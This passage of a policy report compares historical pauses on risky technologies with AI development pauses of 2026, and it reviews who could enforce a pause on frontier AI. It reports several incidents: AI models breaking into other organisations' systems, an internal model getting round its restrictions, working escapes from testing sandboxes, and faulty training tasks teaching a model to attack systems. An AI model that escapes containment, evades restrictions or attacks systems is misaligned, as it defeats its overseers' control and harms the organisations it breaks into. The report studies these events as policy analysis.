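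The engineer recommended that operators turn down the emergency pumps only if another cooling system had been running steadily for ten minutes, or if pressure and temperature had returned to normal. No electricity company received that advice before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. The President's Commission concluded that heeding the warning could have prevented the accident. It also found that relief valves had stuck open nine times before at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the company had not told its other customers about any of these failures.

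Rasmussen's 1975 study, which had reassured many experts, rated small leaks much more likely than the large pipe breaks that preoccupied regulators. The commission noted that, by the study's figures, an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within the roughly 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run. The NRC had not used the study systematically when it reviewed designs. After the accident it created an office to collect and assess reports from operating plants, so that it would notice another incident like the one at Davis-Besse.

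### Research on focusing events

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for an incident that suddenly draws attention to a problem. In his theory of how issues reach a government's agenda, advocates often have a solution ready and wait for something that will make officials want one. This fits what happened in 2014, when laboratory mishaps gave critics of the flu experiments an opening after almost three years of arguing.

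Thomas Birkland defined focusing events precisely enough to test the idea. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), he defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible future harm to a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether an event will have much effect.

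Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Turning attention into action was harder. In his book on the subject, Birkland concluded that the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law, but that Three Mile Island had less concrete results because its effects were hard to see and people had already taken sides on nuclear power. The votes of 1979 support his conclusion, since neither Kemeny's commission nor the House of Representatives would back a moratorium on construction. The licensing halt happened because the NRC already had the power to withhold licences. Birkland mostly studied attention and legislation, so his findings are of little use for understanding regulators who can act without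 a new law.

DeLeo and colleagues add that many disasters do not mobilise anyone, and that a single event seldom leads to new policy. More often, officials act after experience of similar failures has accumulated. This happened with the 737 MAX, when pilots received new instructions after one crash and the fleet was grounded after a second. But failures can accumulate without prompting action when nobody sees the full list, as with the MD-11, whose ten bearing failures over the years had alarmed no one.

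### Whether harm has to come first

Nobody had died when the biologists stopped in 1974, when the NRC shut five reactors in 1979, or when the FAA grounded the 787, and the laboratory mishaps of 2014 made nobody ill. Critics of regulators are therefore literally wrong when they claim, as they sometimes do, that authorities act only after people have died.

People who stopped work because of a forecast alone were mostly stopping their own work. The five reactors are the clearest case of a regulator shutting down running plants before any incident, and that forecast rested on an addition error that engineers could confirm over a weekend. In December 2018, the FAA made a much more alarming forecast of further 737 MAX crashes, but it depended on a guess about pilots, and the agency let the aircraft keep flying. Regulators seem readier to act on a forecast they can check quickly, although two cases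 are weak evidence for a general rule.

Publicity probably matters as much as harm. Davis-Besse didn't meet Birkland's definition because the public never heard of it as a near-disaster, and the engineers who understood it had to persuade colleagues through memoranda. Windsor did meet the definition, since a damaged airliner had landed with a hole in its side, but a private agreement removed the pressure for a public order. Neither warning called for a long pause. A binding repair order after Windsor and a page of instructions after Davis-Besse would have cost far less, but in both cases the people responsible failed by choosing an even weaker response.

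Windsor and Davis-Besse are also famous because disasters followed. They show that ignoring a precursor can be fatal, but not how often a precursor that looks just as bad leads to no accident. Boeing alone sends the FAA about 11 safety reports a day, and most lead to neither a directive nor a crash, so a regulator that stopped flights at every warning would never let them resume.

### Where the AI pauses of 2026 fit

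Incidents triggered most of the AI pauses of 2026, and those pauses began as quickly as aircraft groundings do. The incidents were more like the DC-10 near miss over Windsor than the fatal DC-10 crash near Paris. Models broke into other organisations' systems, but nobody died. OpenAI and Anthropic still stopped parts of their work, which McDonnell Douglas and Babcock & Wilcox had not done after their own near misses.

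The harm that people fear most from frontier AI is also much larger than a break-in. The July incidents were therefore partly evidence for a forecast, as the laboratory mishaps were in 2014, and repairing a sandbox does not settle what a more capable model might do. The first response to a warning was not always broad enough. OpenAI withdrew an internal model before July and then added safeguards, but these were for that model, and the break-in at Hugging Face came out of a security test.

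Two of the year's pauses, OpenAI's restrictions on Astra and Anthropic's November delay, were anticipatory. Such pauses may matter more as models improve, because a model's abilities grow gradually and gradual problems make poor focusing events. DeLeo and colleagues found that even COVID-19, which drew great attention in Congress and the press, did not fit the classic definition, partly because it developed slowly and experts had expected something like it. A threshold written in advance, such as OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks, can set a definite point at which someone has to act. The engineers who understood the problem at Davis-Besse had no such rule to invoke. OpenAI acted when it judged on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level, but the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the company only weeks before, so nobody can tell whether the threshold alone would have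 been enough.

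## What ended each pause: new safety evidence or agreed procedure

How a pause begins is a poor guide to how it will end. The pause that followed the laboratory accidents of 2014 ended with a new review procedure, while the one that followed two battery failures in 2013 ended with a steel box to enclose the battery. Announcements lifting a pause are not much help either, because officials almost always describe the activity as safer than before.

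To tell what ended a pause, it is useful to compare what people knew about the hazard on the day the pause began with what they knew on the day it ended, and to identify any new rule, reviewing body or repair that existed by then. The ending was procedural if the hazard was about as poorly understood as before and the decision to resume would have made no sense without the new rule or body. The ending rested on a demonstrated fix if engineers changed something and had evidence that the change worked. A fix can be sound even when nobody fully understands the original fault.

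The table applies this test to the pauses that have ended.

| Pause | New knowledge about the hazard | New safeguard, rule or body | What the ending rested on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Early evidence that K-12 rarely passes on plasmids | Graded containment, interim NIH rules | Procedure: nobody had tested the main fears |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–1977 | Nothing specific | Residents' review board, city ordinance | Procedure |
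| Five reactors, 1979 | The true earthquake loads on the pipes | Sound calculations, stronger pipes where needed | Fix |
| Reactor licensing, 1979–1980 | How a small leak and a misled crew could melt a core | Lists of requirements, a low-power stage | Mixture: some safeguards in place, the hardest questions put off |
| GMO approvals, 1998–2004 | Scientists judged one sweet corn as safe as ordinary corn | Labels, traceability, a food safety authority | Procedure: the scientists had finished two years earlier |
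| Bird flu experiments, 2012–2013 | Nothing on the chance of an escape | Safety conditions in some countries | Procedure |
| US virus research funding, 2014–2017 | Which experiments add most risk, but not how large the risk is | P3CO review | Procedure, informed by a study |
| DC-10, 1979 | Maintenance had cracked the pylon | Inspections for that damage | Fix |
| 787, 2013 | How heat spread between battery cells, but not why the first one failed | Insulation and a vented steel box | Fix for an unexplained fault |
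| 737 MAX, 2019–2020 | How one bad sensor led to two crashes, plus two unrelated faults | New software, rerouted wiring, pilot training | Fix |
| MD-11, 2025–2026 | One broken bearing could break both lugs | Stronger bearing, regular replacement | Fix |
| OpenAI's long-running internal model, 2026 | How it got round restrictions | New tests, a monitor for whole sessions | Fix, checked on a small replay |
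| OpenAI's largest training run, August 2026 | Astra attacked nothing in tests modelled on the July break-in | Tighter security, more monitoring | Mixture: good evidence about the model, less about its sandbox |
| OpenAI's training and testing, September 2026 | Working routes out of the sandboxes | Repairs, no internet access | Fix |
| Anthropic's evaluations and training tasks, August 2026 | Faulty tasks can teach a model to attack other systems | Rules for outside testers, automatic blocking | Mixture |

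The research and approval pauses ended mainly because procedures were agreed, the aircraft groundings mainly because the aircraft were fixed, and the reactor licensing halt through a mix of agreed procedures and fixes. None of the fifteen pauses ended because research had shown that the feared hazard did not exist. The European halt comes closest, but governments continued it for two years after scientists had cleared the sweet corn.

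Some of these judgments are debatable. Much of the reasoning that reassured biologists in 1977 was already in a report at Asilomar that few people had time to absorb, so judgments about what people knew depend on which people are meant.

### Exceptions within each group

Among the research pauses, the US virus funding pause came closest to ending because of new safety evidence, since Gryphon's study influenced the scope of the rule that followed. But the study did not settle whether the riskiest experiments were safe enough, which the pause was supposed to help decide.

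Some groundings were partly procedural. The FAA stopped Boeing from certifying its own new 737 MAX aircraft because it had doubts about Boeing rather than about any component, and no engineering discovery explains why China kept the aircraft grounded for two more years.

The NRC ended the five-reactor shutdown on the basis of calculations and repairs alone, but it let Sequoyah load fuel, and later run at full power, before it had settled all the safeguards it wanted.

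OpenAI's restart in August 2026 is the most awkward exception, because it was based on better measurements than any of the research pauses and still went wrong within weeks. The tests measured Astra's behaviour, but the weakness OpenAI found in September was in its sandboxes, so the new evidence could be accurate and still miss the problem.

### Why supporters accept procedural endings

Waiting sometimes produces no evidence. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023), a summary of case studies for the research group AI Impacts, gives solar geoengineering as an example. One reason opponents give for blocking field experiments is that nobody has shown the technique to be safe, but that evidence is missing largely because people have opposed even small experiments. Biologists would have had the same problem with the polyoma tests if they had kept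 the 1974 deferral in place.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model this formally in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, people learn about a technology by scaling it up, which may lock in harm because scaling is irreversible, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The firm that controls the pace may know more than the regulator, and it may bear less of the harm or receive more of the gain than society does.

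The two economists prove that a regulator gets the best guaranteed result, across everything the firm might know and all the preferences they allow it, by capping the technology's scale and revising the cap as information arrives. This is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would not later have reason to replace. In these terms, a pause is a cap that stays fixed for a while. The NRC's low-power licences raised the cap by a small step, which is closer to this policy than a long halt or a full release would have been. But the proof assumes that the regulator sets each cap at the best level its information allows, whereas the biologists at Asilomar were guessing at the right limits.

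The simple model of a pause gives a rough test for when supervised work is worth its risk. The earlier figures were a 5 percent chance of danger, a harm of 1,000, and a loss of 12 from a six-month pause. If waiting alone catches the danger only one time in ten, the pause has a total expected loss of 12 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 57, which is worse than the 50 expected from going ahead at once.

Now let scientists do supervised experiments during those six months, at 1 percent of the expected harm of unrestricted work. If the work is dangerous, the experiments cost an expected 10, which adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to the total. If they raise the chance of catching the danger to six in ten, the remaining expected harm falls to 20 and the total to 32.5. More generally, supervised work pays when

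s < Δq,

where s is its expected harm as a share of the harm from unrestricted work, and Δq is the increase in the chance of catching the danger in time. The probability and size of the danger cancel out.

A reactor at 5 percent power or a weak strain of bacteria passes this test easily. A flu virus that spreads between people may not. Keeping the experiment small does not reduce the harm of the worst outcome, so s depends on how rarely the virus escapes, and Gryphon found that nobody had good enough data to estimate this. The argument for learning under supervision is therefore weakest for this kind of flu research, where officials have relied on it most.

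### Why critics distrust them

Critics suspect that pauses ended by agreed procedure often end because of a deadline or fatigue, and are then described as ending because it was safe. At Asilomar, Singer asked Watson what had changed in six months, and her question would be hard to answer for most pauses that ended by procedure. After Three Mile Island, the NRC faced a six-month presidential deadline and postponed the slowest and most expensive improvements. Some of them could reasonably wait, but a regulator in a hurry would have postponed much the same ones.

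Parson and Herzog doubt that Europe's halt on GMOs clarified any risks, partly because many opponents had objections other than risk and distrusted the expert assessors. They suggest it may still have eased the conflict by exhausting both sides until they were willing to give up their absolutist positions, a benefit unrelated to whether the crops were safe.

They are harsher about the bird flu pause of 2012. Researchers resumed work before the government completed a risk assessment. Wain-Hobson complained in *Nature* in 2013 that many of them had used the time for "an academic exercise of self-justification". At the one meeting with broader participation, a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, judged it more dangerous to lift the moratorium than to keep it. Parson and Herzog conclude that an exit condition has to be strict enough to convince outsiders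 that somebody really assessed the risk.

Review bodies can also go unused, as critics say of P3CO, or refuse too much. Korzekwa observes that regulators take the blame for approvals that go badly but get little credit for those that go well, and are rarely held responsible for good things they prevented. Which failure is more likely depends on who runs the procedure. NIH wanted to fund the research it was screening, while European ministers faced voters who disliked GMOs.

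### What happened after the work resumed

Recombinant DNA is the strongest example in favor of ending a pause by agreed procedure, because the research has had a clean safety record ever since. That record is weaker evidence for the rules than it appears, because the bacteria would probably have been harmless under looser rules too. One strength of the rules was that they were easy to change. According to Parson and Herzog, NIH began revising its guidelines within months of issuing them, as evidence accumulated that it had overestimated the risks. It had deliberately not made them binding regulations so that it could revise them easily.

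Most biotechnology companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, because they wanted to look prudent and avoid the stricter bills then before Congress. Compliance was imperfect. Besides the San Francisco insulin case, Cook-Deegan examines experiments that went ahead without the agreement Harvard was supposed to have with NIH.

The virus research rules settled much less. The government paused funding 20 months after it issued its 2013 review rules, and P3CO lasted a little over seven years before the next suspension. No outbreak is known to have come from an experiment approved under P3CO, but reviewers approved only two projects, so this barely tests whether the rules prevent outbreaks.

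Parson and Herzog attribute the difference between the two fields largely to how cautious the first rules looked to outsiders. Recombinant DNA researchers began with strict containment and loosened it, while many people saw the flu researchers' safeguards as permissive and became more opposed to the work. The hazards also differed. Within a few years, recombinant DNA researchers could show that the K-12 strain of E. coli was feeble, but there was no comparable finding about flu viruses.

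The engineering fixes have mostly worked for the faults they addressed. The 787's steel box contained a later battery failure, which was a direct test of the fix, and the 2024 panel blowout on a MAX was unrelated to the repaired software. FedEx's repaired MD-11s have been flying only since May 2026, far too briefly to test a bearing designed to last thousands of flights. OpenAI's largest training run had the shortest respite, only 23 days.

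### Pauses that nobody can end

Sometimes the people subject to a pause cannot end it themselves. Companies that want to build reactors in California must wait for a federal decision about spent fuel, and the virologists whose projects NIH suspended in 2025 must wait for a review body that only the government can create.

The US moratorium on fetal research shows that an agreed procedure can later block research. Parson and Herzog recount that Congress imposed the moratorium for four months in 1974. The health department lifted it the following year but made certain proposals depend on an ethics board. In 1975 the moratorium would have appeared to end by agreed procedure. But the board closed in 1980, which created a de facto moratorium on those proposals and also blocked research on in vitro fertilisation. In 1985 Congress replaced the de facto moratorium with an outright prohibition, which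 it lifted only in 1993.

The pause on commercial whaling did not end when its scientific condition was met. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the body of governments that regulates whaling, voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from 1986 and to reconsider after a scientific assessment in 1990. The assessment found that whalers could hunt some stocks sustainably under quotas. Governments opposed to whaling then wanted new procedures to enforce the quotas, the chairman of the scientific committee resigned, and the talks stalled. Many of those governments objected to killing whales at all, so no finding about whale numbers would have satisfied them. The four European governments that voted against sweet corn after getting the labelling rules they had demanded may also have had objections that those rules could not resolve.

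Other proposals don't clearly define what would end the pause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would lift a worldwide halt on advanced AI once humanity has "justified confidence" that development will not cause a catastrophe, which it expects to take years or decades of focused effort. It would, however, permit more AI activities as understanding improves. In geoengineering, SRM360 reports that the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium until there is scientific and political consensus to lift it. They also recommended a global agreement against deployment, with no conditions for ending it.

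A fixed end date does not guarantee that a pause will end either. Members of the World Trade Organization agreed in 1994 to a five-year moratorium on one kind of complaint about intellectual property. Parson and Herzog found that the members had kept extending it without discussing the substance of the issue.

Finke discusses a possible treaty that would cap the computing power used to train an AI model, and tries to plan around these problems. The treaty would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If governments could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country that wanted to resume training above the cap could exploit this by rejecting every proposal until the term ran out. Finke suggests that the treaty could instead let a chosen subset of members approve the conditions, though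 the countries left out might then have less reason to sign.

Finke also points out that some exit conditions give control to the wrong people. If a treaty ended only after a period without AI incidents, anyone who wanted to prolong it could cause one. If it ended only when a particular country joined a shared AI project, that country could keep it in force by staying out.

### What the time bought

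In the simple model of a pause, q is the chance that the pause reveals or removes the danger in time. Most episodes did much more of one than the other.

The recombinant DNA pause and the 787 grounding led to safeguards but left the central question about the hazard open. Gryphon's study, by contrast, ranked the experiments but left laboratories no better at preventing accidents. The MAX grounding led to both knowledge and safeguards. The MD-11 grounding mostly provided time to combine scattered reports and design a response.

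The European halt is hard to judge. In five and a half years it did almost nothing to reduce any health hazard, since labelling a crop does not make it safer. It did a little more to reduce public distrust, as the governments had said they wanted, although the Council remained deadlocked afterwards.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 may have found the most per day, because the company kept some of the risky activity going under supervision.

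Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow for safeguards, so a dangerous technology can become safe as people find ways to reduce its harms. They assume that making it safe does not get easier as the technology grows, and may get harder, so time to find safeguards is most useful early on.

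## Who could enforce each pause, and who could enforce one on frontier AI

A condition for ending a pause matters only if someone can make people wait until they meet it. In 1974 biologists relied on colleagues' disapproval, backed by the agencies that funded their laboratories, and flu researchers relied on much the same pressure in 2012. The NRC withheld operating licences from finished reactors, European governments withheld market approval from genetically modified crops, the US government withheld grants from virologists, and the FAA withdrew permission to fly.

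| Lever | Legal force | Private and foreign actors | Detecting a breach | Cost to the enforcer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer pressure, with funders behind it | Little, though funders could refuse grants | Worked across borders, weakly on companies | Hard until somebody publishes | Scientists delayed their own research |
| Reactor licences | Binding | Every company in the US, nobody abroad | Easy | Lost electricity, pressure from the president |
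| Market approval | Binding on sellers | Anyone selling in the EU, but not growers elsewhere | Easy for seeds, hard for refined oils | A lost trade case |
| Federal grants | Binding as a condition of the money | Grant holders anywhere, but not privately funded work | Depends on what scientists report | Small |
| Airworthiness | Binding | US-registered aircraft; other countries usually followed | Easy | Disrupted flights, harm to a domestic manufacturer |

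How easily a violation can be detected depends mostly on the size of the facility it requires. A reactor is too large to run in secret, whereas a virologist can do a forbidden experiment unnoticed in an ordinary laboratory.

How long a pause lasts may depend partly on how much the enforcer loses by it. The NRC was holding back electricity that the president wanted, and it issued a full-power licence within 17 months. NIH loses little while virologists wait, and the suspension it began in May 2025 still had no end date 19 months later.

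A frontier training run falls somewhere between a reactor and a virus experiment. The building is enormous and can draw as much electricity as a city, but nobody outside can see whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. At the start of December 2026, the candidate levers compared as follows:

| Lever | Status | What it can stop | Private and foreign actors | Detecting a breach | Cost to the enforcer |
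| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company leaders, boards and staff | In use | Training and release | One company at a time | Hard from outside | Ground lost to rivals |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Nothing by itself | Six signatories | Depends on auditors | Small |
| State laws | Binding duties to disclose | Nothing directly | Large developers active in the state | Depends on company reports | Conflict with the federal government |
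| EU AI Act | Binding | Release in the EU | Any company selling there | Easy for release, hard for training | Lost access to models, conflict with the US |
| US export controls | Binding | Some training by Chinese and other restricted firms | Foreign firms, not American ones at home | Moderate, because of smuggling | Lost chip sales |
| Licences for computing power | Proposal | Training | Potentially everyone | Fairly easy for declared chips | Large |

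### Companies and the White House Accord

A developer's leaders need nobody's permission to stop a training run or to restart it.

A board can legally overrule a company's executives, but doing so can be hard in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to leave unless he was reinstated, and he was back within about five days. Skilled employees could in principle also refuse to work on a training run they thought unsafe, because they are hard to replace and know what a company is training before any outsider does.

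On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it cannot oblige anyone to stop training. Its auditors might still be useful for confirming when a training pause began and ended. Nvidia's signature is notable because it designs most of the chips the other signatories need.

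### American laws that require disclosure

New York, Illinois and California have all passed laws on frontier AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act creates a licence that an official could withhold.

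SB 53 does let the state fine a developer that breaks its own published plan. A company's promise to pause could therefore become enforceable if the company included it in that plan. But the company can also rewrite the plan, as Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

The Trump administration has resisted even disclosure laws. A Utah bill would have required safety plans and incident reports from large companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It failed in the state senate after a letter from the White House, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

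Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors proposed in November to leave stronger state laws in force. Officials would learn more about a training run from audits and reports, but would not gain the power to stop it.

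Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so a law requiring permission to train frontier AI models would need Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

### Europe's power over the market

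The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can examine a model and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 93 of the Act, as published by the Commission, also lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The rules apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

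This is the closest existing equivalent to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft, but it covers only the release of a model. A developer could lose its European customers and keep training in Texas, just as American farmers kept planting modified maize while the EU approved none.

Whether the Act covers incidents during testing is in dispute. After the summer's break-ins, the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the rules do not apply during tests but do apply once a model escapes and affects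 the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could respond to an escape but could not order a pause in training beforehand.

So far the European Commission has only requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and has fined neither. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January.

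### Export controls on rented computing power

The US government's strongest existing power over AI training is its export controls on advanced chips, which it uses mainly against China. On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls, extended them to computing power that companies rent remotely.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides computing power above a set limit to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

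An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 750 of them running at 40 percent of full speed would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The government is therefore claiming authority over clusters far smaller than those that train the leading models.

Some of the rule's other provisions would be useful in a pause:

- It counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing its chips between buildings that work as one, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.
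- It applies to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the owner may then need a new authorisation.
- It looks past the direct customer to companies that train models on behalf of restricted firms, and a data centre that refuses to identify its customers counts as a warning sign, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

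But the licence depends on who the customer is, not on how safe the model is. An export rule also does not govern what an American company does with chips at home. Used alone, it slows the followers but not the leaders. It could make a pause easier by lengthening the lead that a company or country is prepared to give up for safety. It could also make a joint pause harder. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

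### A compute pause, step by step

Several proposals would turn control of computing power into a way of stopping training everywhere. The most detailed on enforcement is by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. One of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, but they are frank about what does not yet exist. Their system would work roughly like this:

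1. **Register the clusters.** Chipmakers report each advanced chip they make and sell, owners report where it goes, and cloud companies check the identity and plans of customers who want a great deal of computing power.
2. **Set a threshold.** An international body, or a group of governments that trust one another, decides how large a training run may be. Regulatory proposals often mention a total of 10²⁵ operations, or a cluster that can do 10²⁰ a second.
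3. **Verify.** Inspectors audit supply chains and data centres and check secure records, produced by the chips themselves, of how many operations they have done.
4. **Respond.** Chips stop automatically when a run reaches the limit. If somebody gets round the limit, governments can seize chips or impose fines.

A cluster that can do 10²⁰ operations a second has about 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, it would finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in about three days and one of 10²⁶ in about 29 days. An inspector who visited every three months could miss an entire training run, so the scheme depends on continuous records.

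Offline licensing would do the most to shift the burden of acting onto developers. Each chip would receive a budget of operations and stop when it had used them, unless an authority issued a new licence. To begin a pause, the authority would only have to stop renewing licences, and a developer that wanted to resume work would have to make its case, as an electricity company had to do before the NRC. Intel already sells processors with features that it can switch on remotely, which suggests that the basic mechanism is feasible.

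Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that manufacturers could add such licences to existing chips through a software update within a year, but a well-funded owner might be able to tamper with them. Developing a sealed module that counts operations more securely would take several years of research. No government has adopted a scheme like this to pause AI.

### Ways around a compute limit

Efficiency gains would weaken a fixed threshold even if everybody obeyed it. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a limit of 10²⁶ operations would permit a model as capable as one that needs 8 × 10²⁶ today. To keep the same cap on abilities, regulators would have to cut the limit to an eighth of its original level, and many more organisations could then exceed it.

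Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the compute limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computing power. They concede that the tests for this are imprecise and would need a wide safety margin. A compute pause would therefore gain time, but it would become harder to enforce each year.

Distributed training is a more direct way around the limit. One proposed safeguard restricts the connections between chips so that nobody can assemble a large cluster. The same paper cites a 2025 Google DeepMind result in which researchers trained models across separate sites at about a hundredth of the usual connection speed and got comparable performance. Limits on connections may therefore not work for long. Counting operations would still work if the regulator could tell which runs belong together. Otherwise, a company might split one run of 10²⁶ operations into a hundred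 parts of 10²⁴, each below a limit of 10²⁵.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, create a different gap. A chip register cannot retrieve files that thousands of people have already copied, and people can adapt those models with far less computing power than it took to train them. The US briefly had a rule restricting exports of some model weights, but it never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The gap matters much more if existing models are already dangerous than if the aim is to stop anyone from building stronger ones.

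A limit on training would not have prevented the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face either, because OpenAI had already trained the models that broke in. A pause meant to prevent such incidents would also have to cover testing and internal use, which are harder to distinguish from ordinary commercial work.

Nuclear weapons provide the best historical test of the objection that a pause could be broken in secret. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, recalls President Kennedy's prediction that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten acquired them, although dozens could have, and South Africa later gave its weapons up. Inspections and controls on nuclear material helped limit the spread, although they did not stop North Korea.

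Chips are harder to track than enriched uranium because companies have already sold millions of them for ordinary purposes. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. A hidden cluster large enough for frontier training would still need a lot of electricity. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

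### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A worldwide limit would need at least the United States and China. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on what the American side calls super intelligence, and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to also compare methods of testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

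None of these agreements limits training. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for more coordination on safety risks, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. An incident channel could still provide some of what a pause needs. If both governments report honestly, a shared record of AI incidents could help them connect early warnings, as the NRC's office for plant reports was meant to do after Three Mile Island.

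### The closest historical matches

Frontier developers need neither a grant nor a licence to train their models, so funders cannot enforce a pause by withholding grants. Peer pressure would mostly fail too, because a company, unlike the biologists of 1974, can profit from its work without publishing it.

Control of a needed input is a better match for frontier AI. The restriction enzyme supplier that backed the Berg letter had this kind of control over laboratories, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group has coordinated controls on nuclear exports since 1974. Advanced chips depend on a similarly small number of suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

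The match is imperfect because an enzyme runs out and a chip lasts for years. The enzyme company could refuse the next order from a laboratory that broke its word, but Nvidia loses most of its control over a chip once it has sold it. Offline licences would restore that control by making the right to use the chip expire. Cloud companies that rent out chips already have this control, because they can end a customer's access. But several of the largest have a stake in frontier AI. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Google trains frontier models of its own.

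Vermeer argues that controls like those on nuclear technology would suit AI if it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical goods that inspectors can monitor. If dangerous AI becomes cheap and widely accessible, he thinks the rules for genetic engineering are a better guide. Efficiency gains push AI towards the second case, so controls on chips may work best in the next few years.

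Reactor licensing is also a partial match. The EU's power to withdraw a model resembles the NRC's decision on an operating licence, since both apply after the model or plant has been built. No government has the equivalent of a construction permit for a training run, although the few companies able to carry one out would be easier to license than thousands of laboratories.

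## Arguments over whether these precedents support pausing frontier AI

The argument that AI developers should pause their work, as earlier scientists did, reached a wide public in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause by every important developer, and a government moratorium if companies could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

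The signatories argued that society had "hit pause" on other dangerous technologies, listing in a note human cloning, heritable changes to human DNA, gain-of-function research and eugenics. Only gain-of-function research is a clear case of a pause that began and ended. The other three are closer to lasting prohibitions, which people support largely because of ethical objections that no safety test would resolve. Days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gave a better example, saying that biologists had halted experiments, agreed on rules at Asilomar and then made "huge progress in biotechnology".

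Developers ignored the letter, and so did many of its authors and signatories, according to Vermeer. The institute had already conceded that building the regulators and auditing systems it wanted would take longer than six months. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. More than 134,000 people signed the statement, but nobody had adopted it as policy by the end of 2026.

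### What people asked for in 2026

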